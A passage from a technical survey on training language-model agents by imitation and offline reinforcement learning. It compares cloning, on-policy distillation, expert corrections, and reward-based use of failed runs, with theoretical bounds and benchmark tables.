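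In tasks with a fixed amount of motor noise, learners also did better when they imitated experts that had trained with more noise than the task contained. Such an expert tends to take similar actions in similar states, so the learner loses less when it confuses one state with another. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and it disappeared when the target environment was deterministic.

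### A small student with a large teacher

In language models, misspecification often comes from the size of the student. A toy example shows how on-policy distillation can help. Suppose that a teacher writes either AA or BB, each half the time, and that the student is too simple to take its first letter into account when it writes the second. Cloning minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over what the teacher writes:

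$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{teacher}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y)}\right]$$

The best such student writes A or B with equal probability each time, so half of its output is AB or BA, which the teacher would never write. On-policy distillation often uses the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two policies and averages over what the student writes. This divergence is infinite if the student has any chance of writing AB or BA, so the best student always writes AA or always writes BB. It never writes anything the teacher wouldn't, but it leaves out one of the teacher's two outputs.

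The toy task has only two decisions, so the benefit does not depend on errors accumulating over a long run. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) likewise treats the expert's absence from the policy class as a reason online imitation helps, separate from error accumulation. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a result in which misspecification limits what a learner can extract from fixed data even when the task has a single decision.

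The arithmetic experiment with the two Gemma models is probably an example of this, since the teacher has almost four times as many parameters as the student. But Sriraman and colleagues point out that on-policy distillation also beats cloning when the teacher and student share an architecture. The student should be able to represent the teacher in that case, so there must also be another explanation.

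### When the expert makes mistakes

Their own explanation is that experts are noisy. They suppose that there is a clean expert $\pi^*$, which the developer would like to match, but that the learner has access only to a corrupted version:

$$\pi^*_\eta(a \mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s)+\eta\,\nu(a \mid s)$$

At each step, the action comes from a noise distribution $\nu$ with probability $\eta$, and from the clean expert otherwise. The run then continues from the resulting state. This could describe a person who makes accidental mistakes, or a teacher model that samples an unlikely token and continues reasoning from it.

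A recorded run shows what to do at the end of the correct path only if the expert has stayed on that path until then. The chance of getting through $H$ steps without noise is $(1-\eta)^H$, so useful examples of late decisions become exponentially rare. Sriraman and colleagues prove that cloning, even when the learner knows $\eta$ and $\nu$, needs a number of runs of order

$$n \approx (1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon}$$

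where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept, for a task worth at most 1. This form of the bound applies when the clean expert is deterministic, and under a somewhat weaker condition on the noise. They also construct tasks on which no offline method can escape the exponential growth.

With $\eta = 0.1$, the first factor is $0.9^{-22}$, or about 10, for a 20-step task and $0.9^{-102}$, or about 46,000, for a 100-step task. Ignoring constants, if 400 clean demonstrations were enough, the noisy expert would need to supply about 4,000 for the shorter task and more than 18 million for the longer one. Discarding failed runs would not solve this, because only about one run in 38,000 completes 100 steps without noise.

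The situation changes if the learner acts and the same noisy expert says what it would do in each state. The expert may give a wrong answer at step 10, but the learner does not follow it, so the question at step 11 is unaffected. Each answer comes from the clean expert with probability $1-\eta$, however late in the task it comes. The general bound for this form of learning is of order

$$n \approx \frac{H^2\log|\Pi|}{(1-\eta)^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

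Going from 20 steps to 100 multiplies the online bound by 25 and the offline requirement by about 4,600. But the online bound starts much higher because it has $\varepsilon^2$ in the denominator. Taken at face value, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it becomes smaller than the offline requirement only at about 120 steps.

A second, more favourable online result assumes that the clean expert is deterministic, that $\eta$ is at most $\alpha$, and that the noise gives no single action a probability above $\rho$, with $\alpha(1+\rho)<1$. The learner then needs about $\log|\Pi|/\big(\varepsilon(1-\alpha(1+\rho))^2\big)$ rounds and doesn't have to know the noise in advance. If $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, it needs about $25\log|\Pi|$ rounds, however many steps the task has. The offline figure is about $200\log|\Pi|$ at 20 steps and $930{,}000\log|\Pi|$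 at 100.

These are worst cases, in which a mistake can make the rest of the run useless. The expert runs that developers collect for software repair often contain an error followed by its correction, and such runs are still worth copying.

### Testing the noisy-expert theory

The first experiment is designed to be close to the worst case. A small transformer learns to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down the running total after each one. At each step, the expert has a 20 per cent chance of writing a random digit, which is right one time in seven. After its first wrong total, the expert writes only random digits. About three in 1,000 of the expert's recorded runs are correct from beginning to end.

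Cloning learned fastest with a clean expert, as the horizon-free theorem would suggest, but it learned nothing from the noisy expert, even after more than a million runs. Standard on-policy distillation, in which the student samples its tokens, also failed with the noisy expert. A variant called NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning), in which the student always writes the token to which it assigns the highest probability, reached perfect accuracy.

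That one change made such a difference because the student's own random choices also produce wrong totals, and this expert gives no useful guidance after a wrong total, whoever made the mistake. Querying an expert on the learner's states helps only if the expert can still give good guidance there. Two papers on agents raise the same concern. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) warns that early student errors can lead a conversation away from states where the teacher is reliable, so it weights the teacher's signal differently across turns. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) has the teacher step in during the run to bring it back to familiar states.

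On some addition problems of intermediate length, the clone learned faster from slightly noisy data than from clean data, probably because the noise exposed it to states off the correct path.

In the second experiment, Sriraman and colleagues returned to GSM8K and made the 1-billion-parameter teacher noisy by raising its sampling temperature to 4. At that setting, the teacher often wrote random characters and solved none of the problems. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation lowered the student's score from 9.1 per cent to zero, while the reverse-KL version of NAIL raised it. According to the paper's main text, only this version remained effective, but according to the appendix, the forward-KL version also improved on the student's original score.

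A student model can learn arithmetic from a teacher even when a high temperature makes all of the teacher's answers wrong. A higher temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order, so the correct next token can still be the most probable one even when the teacher seldom samples it. A method that reads the teacher's probabilities can use that. Few developers would choose such a teacher, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the benefit in practice.

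### Showing the agent what other actions do

Even a perfect expert's runs do not show what happens after a wrong action. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang and colleagues collect this information by having the model try other actions in the expert's states. Here $a_i^j$ is the $j$-th alternative that the model proposes in state $s_i$, and $s_i^j$ is the resulting state.

The method has two versions. In "implicit world modelling", the model first learns to predict the results, by minimising

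$$-\sum_{i,j}\log p_\theta\big(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j\big)$$

and then clones the expert as usual. The states are text, so this is ordinary next-token prediction.

In "self-reflection", the model compares the results of the expert's action and an alternative, then writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. Suppose the expert bought a blue shirt for $15 and the model proposed a red one for $30. The model might explain that the red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget. It then trains on a mixture of the original demonstrations and these new examples, in which it learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

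The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. The SearchQA figures are F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer, and the others are success rates.

| Environment | Cloning | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (tool calls) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
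| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (search) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The average gain over cloning is 5.3 points for world modelling and 7.3 for self-reflection. Both versions also beat cloning in every environment with two other models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters. World modelling did well in shopping, where pages respond predictably, and self-reflection did best in travel planning, where the agent must satisfy several constraints at once. On WebShop, training with an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat a clone trained on all of them.

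A control experiment supports the idea that the environment's replies are the key factor. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, it scored lower than plain cloning, with 25.0 versus 47.3 on WebShop and 74.2 versus 80.5 on ALFWorld. Using DPO to train the model to prefer the expert's action over the alternatives gave higher scores than cloning, 53.1 and 82.8, but training collapsed within tens of steps, and these figures come from the best checkpoint before the collapse.

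The method doesn't show the agent how to recover from mistakes, because every alternative action starts from a state on the expert's path and the record stops after one step. For example, the agent learns that a wrong click produces an error page, but it doesn't see anyone get back from that page and finish the task.

### Letting the expert take over

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, collect expert demonstrations that begin partway through the student model's own attempts. The student starts to repair a program, and at a randomly chosen turn, up to the thirtieth, the expert takes over and continues to the end. The expert sees the whole history, with no indication that another model wrote it. In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug before the expert took over, found it and fixed it. The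 team keeps the runs that pass the project's tests and trains the student only on the expert's part.

DAgger collects one expert action for each state without executing that action. Letting the expert finish the task instead shows the student a complete recovery and produces a final program to test.

The student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, already fine-tuned on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also served as the expert.

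| Further training data | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0 |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0 |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0 |

The mixture in the third row beat cloning with about a third fewer runs. The gap between 36 and 40 per cent is 20 of the 500 issues, so its exact size is uncertain, but the corrections also beat cloning in experiments with a 7-billion-parameter student.

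The benefit comes from the states the student reaches rather than the actions it takes. Training on the student's part of each run as well lowered the score from 40.0 to 31.8 per cent, which removed almost the whole benefit. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model on its own successful runs made it considerably worse. Selecting runs that passed the tests was not enough either, because some of them contained long loops in which the model kept reading the same files. Leaving those runs in lowered the score to 36.4 per cent.

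Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far cloned students drift from their expert. They ran students and expert on the same ten problems, turned each history into a vector with an embedding model, and compared the two sets of vectors at every turn. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing. Together with the benefit from corrections, this drift makes unfamiliar states a plausible cause of many failures. Drift alone does not prove that the later decisions are worse, since a student can take a different route to a correct fix.

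### Mistakes that the student could have repaired

*PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether an early mistake ruins a run. It used ALFWorld because a program can compute the shortest route to finishing the task from any state. It calls an action a pivotal mistake if the action lengthens that route or makes the task impossible. Of the failed runs by three Qwen3 models, 59 per cent contained such a mistake, typically around turn 8 to 12 of 30.

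They then replayed 72 failed runs by the 8-billion-parameter model from the first pivotal mistake. Without help, the model succeeded in 8 per cent of the replays. Replacing the mistake with the correct action raised this to 59 per cent. Leaving the mistake in place and supplying the correct action on the next two turns raised it to 58 per cent. Two correct actions were therefore enough to recover from most of these mistakes, but the model rarely recovered on its own.

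On-policy distillation did little to teach the student the correct action at pivotal turns. The teacher was a copy of the student with extra information, not a larger model. Over 120 training steps, the overall failure rate fell from 79 to 56 per cent, while failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51 to 49 per cent of all tasks. Training almost eliminated the original wrong actions, but the correct action still had a probability below 1 per cent at every pivotal turn.

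The reason lies in how such methods update the model. If the student samples its actions from its own probabilities $p$, and each action gets a training signal $w$, the expected push towards the recovery action $a^*$ is

$$p(a^*)\,\big(w(a^*)-\mathbb{E}_p[w]\big)$$

An action that the student almost never takes gets almost no push, however good it is, so on-policy distillation shares this limit with RL.

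In PivotOPD, a teacher reads each run and suggests a better action at the likely turning points, along with recovery actions for the next turn or two. A copy of the student writes a response using the recovery action as a hint, and the student learns to write that response without the hint. Training also includes GRPO on the final outcome. With the 8-billion-parameter student, PivotOPD reached 93.0 per cent on ALFWorld, compared with 46.7 for on-policy distillation and 35.3 for GRPO alone, though the best competing method scored 90.8. With a different model, it added 3.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.2 for standard on-policy distillation.

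It is less clear how much of this comes from practising recovery. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student on ALFWorld, a version trained only to avoid mistakes scored 72.5 per cent, compared with 73.7 per cent for the full method. In validation on WebShop, however, adding one turn of recovery raised the score by 21.5 points.

### What each remedy requires

Several of these methods need no reward at all, but they make different demands on the expert.

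| Remedy | What the expert provides | Environment during training | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Actions in the learner's states | Yes | No |
| On-policy distillation, including NAIL | Token probabilities or samples in the learner's states | Yes, for multi-turn tasks | No |
| Early Experience | Recorded runs only | Yes | No |
| On-policy expert corrections | The rest of the run after a handover | Yes | Tests used to select runs |
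| PivotOPD | Better actions and recovery actions | Yes | Outcome of each run |

A developer who has recordings and a working environment but no expert to consult can still use Early Experience. A developer who also has a teacher model can use on-policy distillation, preferably checking that the teacher remains useful in the states the student reaches. On-policy expert corrections could in principle work without the tests, but Lauffer and colleagues did not try that, and the damage from looping runs suggests that an unfiltered version would be risky.

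None of the reward-free methods would teach the support agent in the earlier example to ask its question. It would have to learn this from a reward, unless someone could demonstrate the task using only the information the learner has.

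## Whether flawed data with rewards can beat expert data

Developers usually have far more flawed runs than good ones. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) estimates that the usual pipelines for training agents discard 60 to 75 per cent of the runs they collect because those runs failed. A learner could use the rewards recorded with such runs to work out what to imitate and what to avoid, and might then learn more from them than from the same number of expert runs. In the earlier example, the mediocre support agent's logs taught more than the expert's because they contained a useful question that the expert never asked. Results from real systems are more mixed, and the most dramatic ones come from robots and games.

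### Why noise hurts a cloner and can help a learner that sees rewards

Behaviour cloning copies the frequencies of actions in its data. If the recorded agent clicks the wrong button on 30 per cent of its visits to a page, the clone with the lowest loss does the same, and more data only bring it closer to 30 per cent. Always taking the clone's most probable action would remove this mistake, but not one that the recorded agent makes more often than the right choice.

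*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the problem in coding agents, where ordinary fine-tuning reinforces turns that ended in an error. Tao and colleagues left these turns out of the loss, which raised their model's score by over 2 points. But this works only for errors that a program can detect, such as an invalid command, and not for mistakes like editing the wrong file, which produces no error message.

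When the data includes rewards, a model can learn from a wrong click. The low return that follows lowers the click's estimated value. The data also shows what the page looks like afterwards and how some runs recovered.

Such a learner can also do trajectory stitching. To put numbers on the earlier maze example, suppose that each step costs 0.02, that reaching the exit earns 1, and that the data contain two runs:

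- One run gets to the middle in 5 steps, wanders for 20 more and never finds the exit. Its return is −0.50.
- The other takes 20 steps to reach the middle and 5 more to reach the exit. Its return is 0.50.

Filtered behaviour cloning keeps the second run and copies all 25 steps. A method that works backwards from the exit gives the middle a value of 0.90, because the best recorded continuation takes 5 steps. The quick route to the middle is worth $0.90-0.10=0.80$ and the slow route $0.90-0.40=0.50$. The learner therefore takes the quick route from the failed run, follows the 5-step continuation to the exit, and leaves the maze in 10 steps.

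Stitching works here because both runs pass through the same state. In a conversation, the state is the whole history, so two runs hardly ever share one exactly. A language model has to recognise that two different histories are equivalent for the task, which is much harder than comparing positions in a maze.

Learning values from fixed data has a danger of its own. An action that appears once and succeeds by luck gets too high an estimate, and a learner that always picks the highest value will seek out such errors. It cannot try the action to find out. Conservative offline RL therefore subtracts a penalty from the value of each action, and the penalty shrinks as the data contain more examples of it:

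$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \text{penalty}(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\hat p(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')$$

The hats mark estimates from the data.

### Coverage and critical states

This kind of algorithm is the subject of the main theoretical comparison, by Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*. They consider a task with $|\mathcal S|$ states, a total reward of at most 1 and a dataset of $N$ recorded steps. Their measure of data quality is the coverage coefficient $C^*$, the smallest number for which

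$$\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^*$$

for every state and action. Here $d^*(s,a)$ is the share of its time that the best policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of the data with that state and action. If the best policy spends 10 per cent of its time on a step that makes up 2 per cent of the data, $C^*$ is at least 5. If the data come from the best policy itself, $C^*=1$.

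Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds on the reward each learner loses relative to the best policy are

$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|\mathcal S|H}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H}{N}$$

The first term for cloning does not contain $N$, so collecting more data does not reduce it. With $H=100$ and $C^*=1.01$, it is 0.5, or half of the total possible reward. Both terms for offline RL shrink towards zero as the data grow.

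Rewards bring no general advantage when the data are perfect ($C^*=1$). Kumar and colleagues prove that every offline method then loses at least about $|\mathcal S|H/N$ in the worst case, and cloning matches this bound without using rewards. The remaining loss comes from states missing from the data, and the recorded rewards provide no information about those states.

Data from a near-perfect expert can favour RL if few decisions matter much. Kumar and colleagues call a state non-critical if it offers many actions that are almost as good as the best one, meaning that

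$$\max_{a'}Q^*(s,a')-Q^*(s,a)\le \frac{\varepsilon}{H}$$

where $Q^*$ is the value under the best policy. Dividing by $H$ keeps the total loss within $\varepsilon$ even if the learner gives up a little at every step. A robot crossing a wide hall can take many directions and still arrive, but at a narrow doorway only a few will do, so the doorway is critical. Along a cliff edge every state is critical. For a coding agent, the order in which it opens files is probably non-critical, while the choice of what to change is critical.

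A learner with rewards needs to find only one of the good actions in each non-critical state, while a cloner uses data to match the expert's exact mixture of them, even though any of them would work. If a run contains about one critical decision, the paper proves that a suitable offline RL method does at least as well as cloning, up to constants. However, the proof assumes that the data contain enough examples of every action in every state, and expert recordings rarely do.

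### The square root of the horizon

The best-known result in the paper compares RL on noisy data with cloning on expert data. It assumes that any state and action that takes up at least $b/H$ of the best policy's time also makes up at least a fraction $b$ of the data. The bound for offline RL is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{bN}}+\frac{H}{bN}+\sqrt b+\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|}{N}$$

$|\mathcal S|$ and $H$ are multiplied together in the bound for cloning but appear in separate terms here. Setting $b=\sqrt H/N$, Kumar and colleagues obtain a loss that grows as $\sqrt H$, while the bound for cloning expert data grows as $H$. At these rates, a task 100 times as long makes the RL bound 10 times as large and the cloning bound 100 times as large.

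At that setting, though, the bound is uninformative. The total reward is at most 1, so no learner can lose more than 1, and $\sqrt H$ exceeds 1 for any task of more than one step. The bound becomes useful with better coverage. For example, with 10,000 states, a horizon of 100, a million recorded steps, $b=0.005$ and $C^*=2$, the four terms are about 0.14, 0.02, 0.07 and 0.02. They add up to 0.25, while the bound for cloning expert data is 1.

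These figures come from comparing two guarantees, and a cloner may do far better than its guarantee. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of the earlier work, which compares only upper bounds. The growth with $H$ also depends on whether one counts steps or demonstrations. A full demonstration contains about $H$ steps, so $|\mathcal S|H/N$ is $|\mathcal S|$ divided by the number of demonstrations. Counted in demonstrations, cloning expert data has no penalty for long tasks, which agrees with Foster, Block and Misra.

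### Equal amounts of data in robots and games

The experiments are stronger evidence than the bounds. Kumar and colleagues used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which keeps its value estimates low for actions that the data do not support. In three simulated robot-arm tasks, a scripted program supplied the expert data, and a noisy version of the program supplied an equal amount of flawed data, including failed attempts.

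| Success rate (%) | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |

Flawed data with rewards clearly beat expert data here. The middle columns show that changing the data helped more than changing the method on all three tasks. On the first task, switching from cloning to tuned CQL on the same expert data added 9 points, and then switching CQL to the noisy data added another 62. The difference was smaller on the other two tasks.

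Wider coverage can also help a model trained by imitation, so some of that benefit may not depend on rewards. In *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), a robot policy trained on smooth, repetitive recordings never succeeded. Adding noise to the recorded behaviour raised its success rate to 81 per cent, and then removing idle frames and poorly suited examples raised it to 95 per cent. Noise is good material for imitation when it leads a competent demonstrator into unfamiliar states and a correction follows, but noise that ends in failure is useful mainly when the learner receives a signal that the attempt failed.

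Offline RL also needed careful tuning. Across 11 comparisons on expert data, from tasks including mazes and a simulated hand, untuned CQL did worse than cloning in nine and better in one. After tuning, it did better in eight and worse in two. Kumar and colleagues tuned it without running the policy in the environment, for example by adding regularisation when the value estimates became extremely negative. They also gave cloning an advantage by reporting its best checkpoint. Offline RL with default settings is therefore unlikely to improve much on cloning, at least when the data come from an expert.

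On seven Atari games, CQL trained on noisy data again beat cloning trained on expert data. It also beat a simpler method that estimates the values of the recorded policy and improves on it only once. The theory predicts this when good behaviour requires joining parts of several runs, since each round of improvement can build on the last.

All these tests used small networks that each learned one simulated task from scratch. A language model starts with broad knowledge of the world, so it may need far fewer examples of what not to do.

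### LMRL-Gym and the first tests with language

Abdulhai and colleagues extended the comparison to language models in 2023 with LMRL Gym, using models from the GPT-2 family with at most 1.5 billion parameters. LMRL Gym's eight tasks are a maze, a text adventure called Text-Nav, Wordle, chess, chess endgames, Twenty Questions, guessing a person's home city and selling a car. The maze and Text-Nav each have a fully observed version and a partially observed version that omits the player's location.

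For the games, a maze solver, a chess engine or a similar program produced near-optimal runs. The team then added bad actions or runs by weaker policies, until only 11 per cent of the maze runs reached the goal. For the conversations, they generated an initial set with GPT-3.5, trained smaller models on it and had these models talk to each other.

*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines two offline RL methods included in the benchmark. Monte Carlo (MC) returns fits an action's value to the total reward that followed it in the record. Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) bases an action's value on the estimated value of the next state, which allows stitching. In the two-run maze example, MC returns would rate the quick route at −0.50 because that run failed, while ILQL could rate it at 0.80. Both methods then raise the probabilities of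 actions with high values.

In the results, 0 is the lowest possible return, 50 the average return in the dataset and 100 the highest possible return.

| Task | Cloning | Filtered cloning | MC returns | ILQL | PPO (online) | Filtered cloning (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (fully observed) | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 | 57.4 |
| Maze (partially observed) | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 | 53.1 |
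| Text-Nav (fully observed) | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 | 74.5 |
| Text-Nav (partially observed) | 49.7 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 | 95.2 |
| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 | 47.2 |
| Endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 | 36.2 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 55.2 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 | 31.6 |
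| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 40.4 |

An RL method had the best score on every task, and in that sense Abdulhai and colleagues are right that the RL algorithms outperform cloning on all tasks. But not every RL method beat plain cloning on every task. In the partially observed maze, PPO scored 42.4 and plain cloning 53.1, and MC returns also fell slightly short of plain cloning there and in chess. The other 27 of the 30 comparisons between an RL method and plain cloning favour RL, though by less than a point in chess. Filtered cloning was a stronger baseline, beating PPO on Twenty Questions and in the partially observed maze, and both PPO and ILQL on Car Dealer.

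Plain cloning performed much as the theory suggests. In seven of the ten rows, it scored within nine points of 50, the average of the data it copied. Filtering lowered the score in four rows, including from 35.1 to 17.7 in the endgames.

ILQL did better than MC returns in the mazes, in Text-Nav and in Wordle, but worse on all three conversational tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that methods like ILQL are harder to scale to complex text. Equivalent histories are also much easier to recognise in a maze than in a negotiation, so stitching may have helped less in the conversational tasks.

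All the offline methods learned from the same flawed data, and nobody trained a clone on an equal number of expert runs. The benchmark is therefore evidence that rewards help a learner get more out of flawed data, but it did not test whether learning this way beats cloning expert demonstrations. PPO also had the advantage of collecting up to 100,000 new samples.

Simpler uses of reward can also work. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) weights each recorded conversation by its reward and then fine-tunes as usual. In one test, its two versions were 65.8 and 62.5 per cent accurate. STaR-GATE, which imitates selected conversations, reached 60.8 per cent, and DPO reached 28.3 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the lead over imitation is uncertain.

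### What failed runs by an expert contain

Several recent methods for language agents use rewards to find the useful parts of failed runs, and then clone these parts. These methods don't use a value function.

Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, applied this to WebShop, a simulated shop in which GPT-4 completes only 35.6 per cent of the tasks. Its failed runs often contain something a weaker student needs to learn, such as turning to the next page when every product on the first is too expensive. The method, called EEF, works as follows:

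1. The student clones the expert's successful runs.
2. The developer places the student in up to five evenly spaced states from each expert run and lets it finish the task alone.
3. If the student succeeds from one of these states on a task it could not otherwise solve, the expert actions leading there were useful. The student learns them along with its own successful ending.
4. If the student succeeds from one state but fails from the next, the expert probably made a mistake in between. The student then learns a way to recover from the later state, provided that some attempt found one.
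5. The student trains on the selected actions, and the process repeats.

The student model in these experiments was Llama 3 8B. The second WebShop column uses a random quarter of the expert runs. ScienceWorld is a set of simulated science experiments.

| Success rate (%) | WebShop, 11,338 expert runs | WebShop, 2,835 expert runs | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all expert runs | 37.2 | 39.6 | 53.0 |
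| Cloning successful expert runs | 46.4 | 39.6 | 61.0 |
| Adding the student's own successes | 53.6 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| EEF, failures by GPT-4 | 58.4 | 46.8 | 68.5 |
| EEF, failures by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 62.0 | 50.0 | – |

On the full WebShop data, adding failed runs to a cloner's training set lowered its score by 9 points, while adding the useful parts of them to an already stronger method raised that method's score by about 5. The methods in the third and fourth rows use the same number of attempts per task, so comparing them is fair. The method in the last row uses nearly twice as many, which may explain some of its lead. Even so, failures by GPT-3.5 helped a student that had already learned from GPT-4, although GPT-3.5 succeeds on only 23.2 per cent of tasks and costs a thirtieth as much.

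EEF needs an environment that the developer can reset to any state. Resetting is easy in a simulated shop but often impossible on a live website or in a conversation with a customer.

### Larger models and harder tasks

Ding's method avoids resets by changing the goal. If an agent compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the price limit, it has failed its task, but the same run would satisfy a request with a higher limit. One language model writes such a request, and a second, independently trained model checks that the run satisfies it. Human reviewers inspected a sample of the accepted pairs of requests and runs for WebArena, a set of web tasks, and judged 97.1 per cent to be valid.

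| Success rate (%) | GPT-4o, WebArena | Qwen2.5-72B, WebArena | GPT-4o, ToolBench | Qwen2.5-72B, ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.7 | 20.9 | 53.2 | 60.1 |
| Cloning failed runs as they are | 18.0 | 25.6 | 61.4 | 68.9 |
| Cloning successful runs | 22.3 | 29.9 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| AgentHER | 29.9 | 37.7 | 75.4 | 83.5 |

The advantage over cloning successes is about 8 points in every column, so it holds for models much larger than GPT-2. Even the unaltered failures improved the models, presumably by teaching them the format of the task. AgentHER had more data than the clone of successful runs, with 3,000 failures available in addition to 500 successes on WebArena, so the comparison is uneven. However, processing all 3,000 failures cost only $2.98.

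A simpler version of the method, using half the successful runs, matched a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate all of them. The method helped little with runs that failed because a tool crashed, since these rarely accomplish anything that a new request could describe.

Failed software repairs are harder to relabel, because a patch that fails its tests is seldom the right answer to some other issue. Lv, E and colleagues (2026), in *FailForge*, also doubt that one can pick out the good steps of a failed repair. An agent may overlook a relevant file early on and fail much later, without any single step being clearly wrong. Their teacher model, Kimi-K2.6, failed all five attempts on 832 of 2,401 repair tasks. For each of these tasks, it used the failed attempts and the official fix to write general advice on how to investigate such a problem. It then retried the tasks with that advice,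 and the student model learned from the successful retries with the advice removed.

| Extra data for Qwen3.5-4B | SWE-bench Verified, first attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the teacher's initial successes | 59.6 |
| Five more ordinary attempts per failed task | 63.0 |
| Five attempts with a hint about the specific bug | 63.8 |
| Five attempts with general advice | 66.2 |

Hints led to success on more of the failed tasks than advice did, but produced a weaker student model. The method recovered over 26 per cent of the failed tasks. It relies on knowing the official fix, which is available only for past issues. The final step still trains the student to imitate successful runs, and the failures are used to produce better demonstrations.

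Successful runs are not always the best ones to train on. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) warns that keeping only successful runs can remove the failed installations and abandoned repairs that would teach an agent to diagnose problems. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model scored 26.1 after training on runs selected by outcome and 30.7 after training on runs selected by how the agent had worked. However, selecting by outcome improved results in one more of the 12 settings than selecting by process did.

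A learner can also see its failed attempt before trying again. *FC-SWE* (2026) trains coding agents by RL with the failed patch and the test results in the prompt for the second attempt. Within two attempts, its model resolved 52.8 per cent of issues, compared with 47.9 per cent for a version that retried without seeing the failure. When the failed first attempt received the same reward as the successful second one, the success rate during training dropped before recovering, so each attempt needs a reward based on its own result.

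### Wrong answers in mathematics

Wrong solutions to mathematics problems often contain several correct steps, which makes them useful for studying flawed data. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems with solutions, then trained 7-billion-parameter models on them. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions worked as well as fine-tuning it on expert solutions to twice as many problems. Setlur and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's own solutions being easier for it to fit.

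Adding more of these correct solutions stopped helping, and on GSM8K it eventually hurt performance. A solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong or irrelevant step, and a model trained to imitate the solution learns that step too. When the team deliberately inserted such steps into solutions that still ended correctly, a model trained on those solutions did worse than the model that had generated them.

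Training on wrong solutions helped to remove these habits. For each wrong solution, the team sampled continuations from every step to estimate the chance of still reaching the right answer. They found the first step at which this chance was lowest, and used DPO to make the solution up to that point less likely relative to a correct solution. This helped as much as training on eight times as many problems with expert solutions. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones was no better than fine-tuning, because this also penalises the good steps in a wrong solution.

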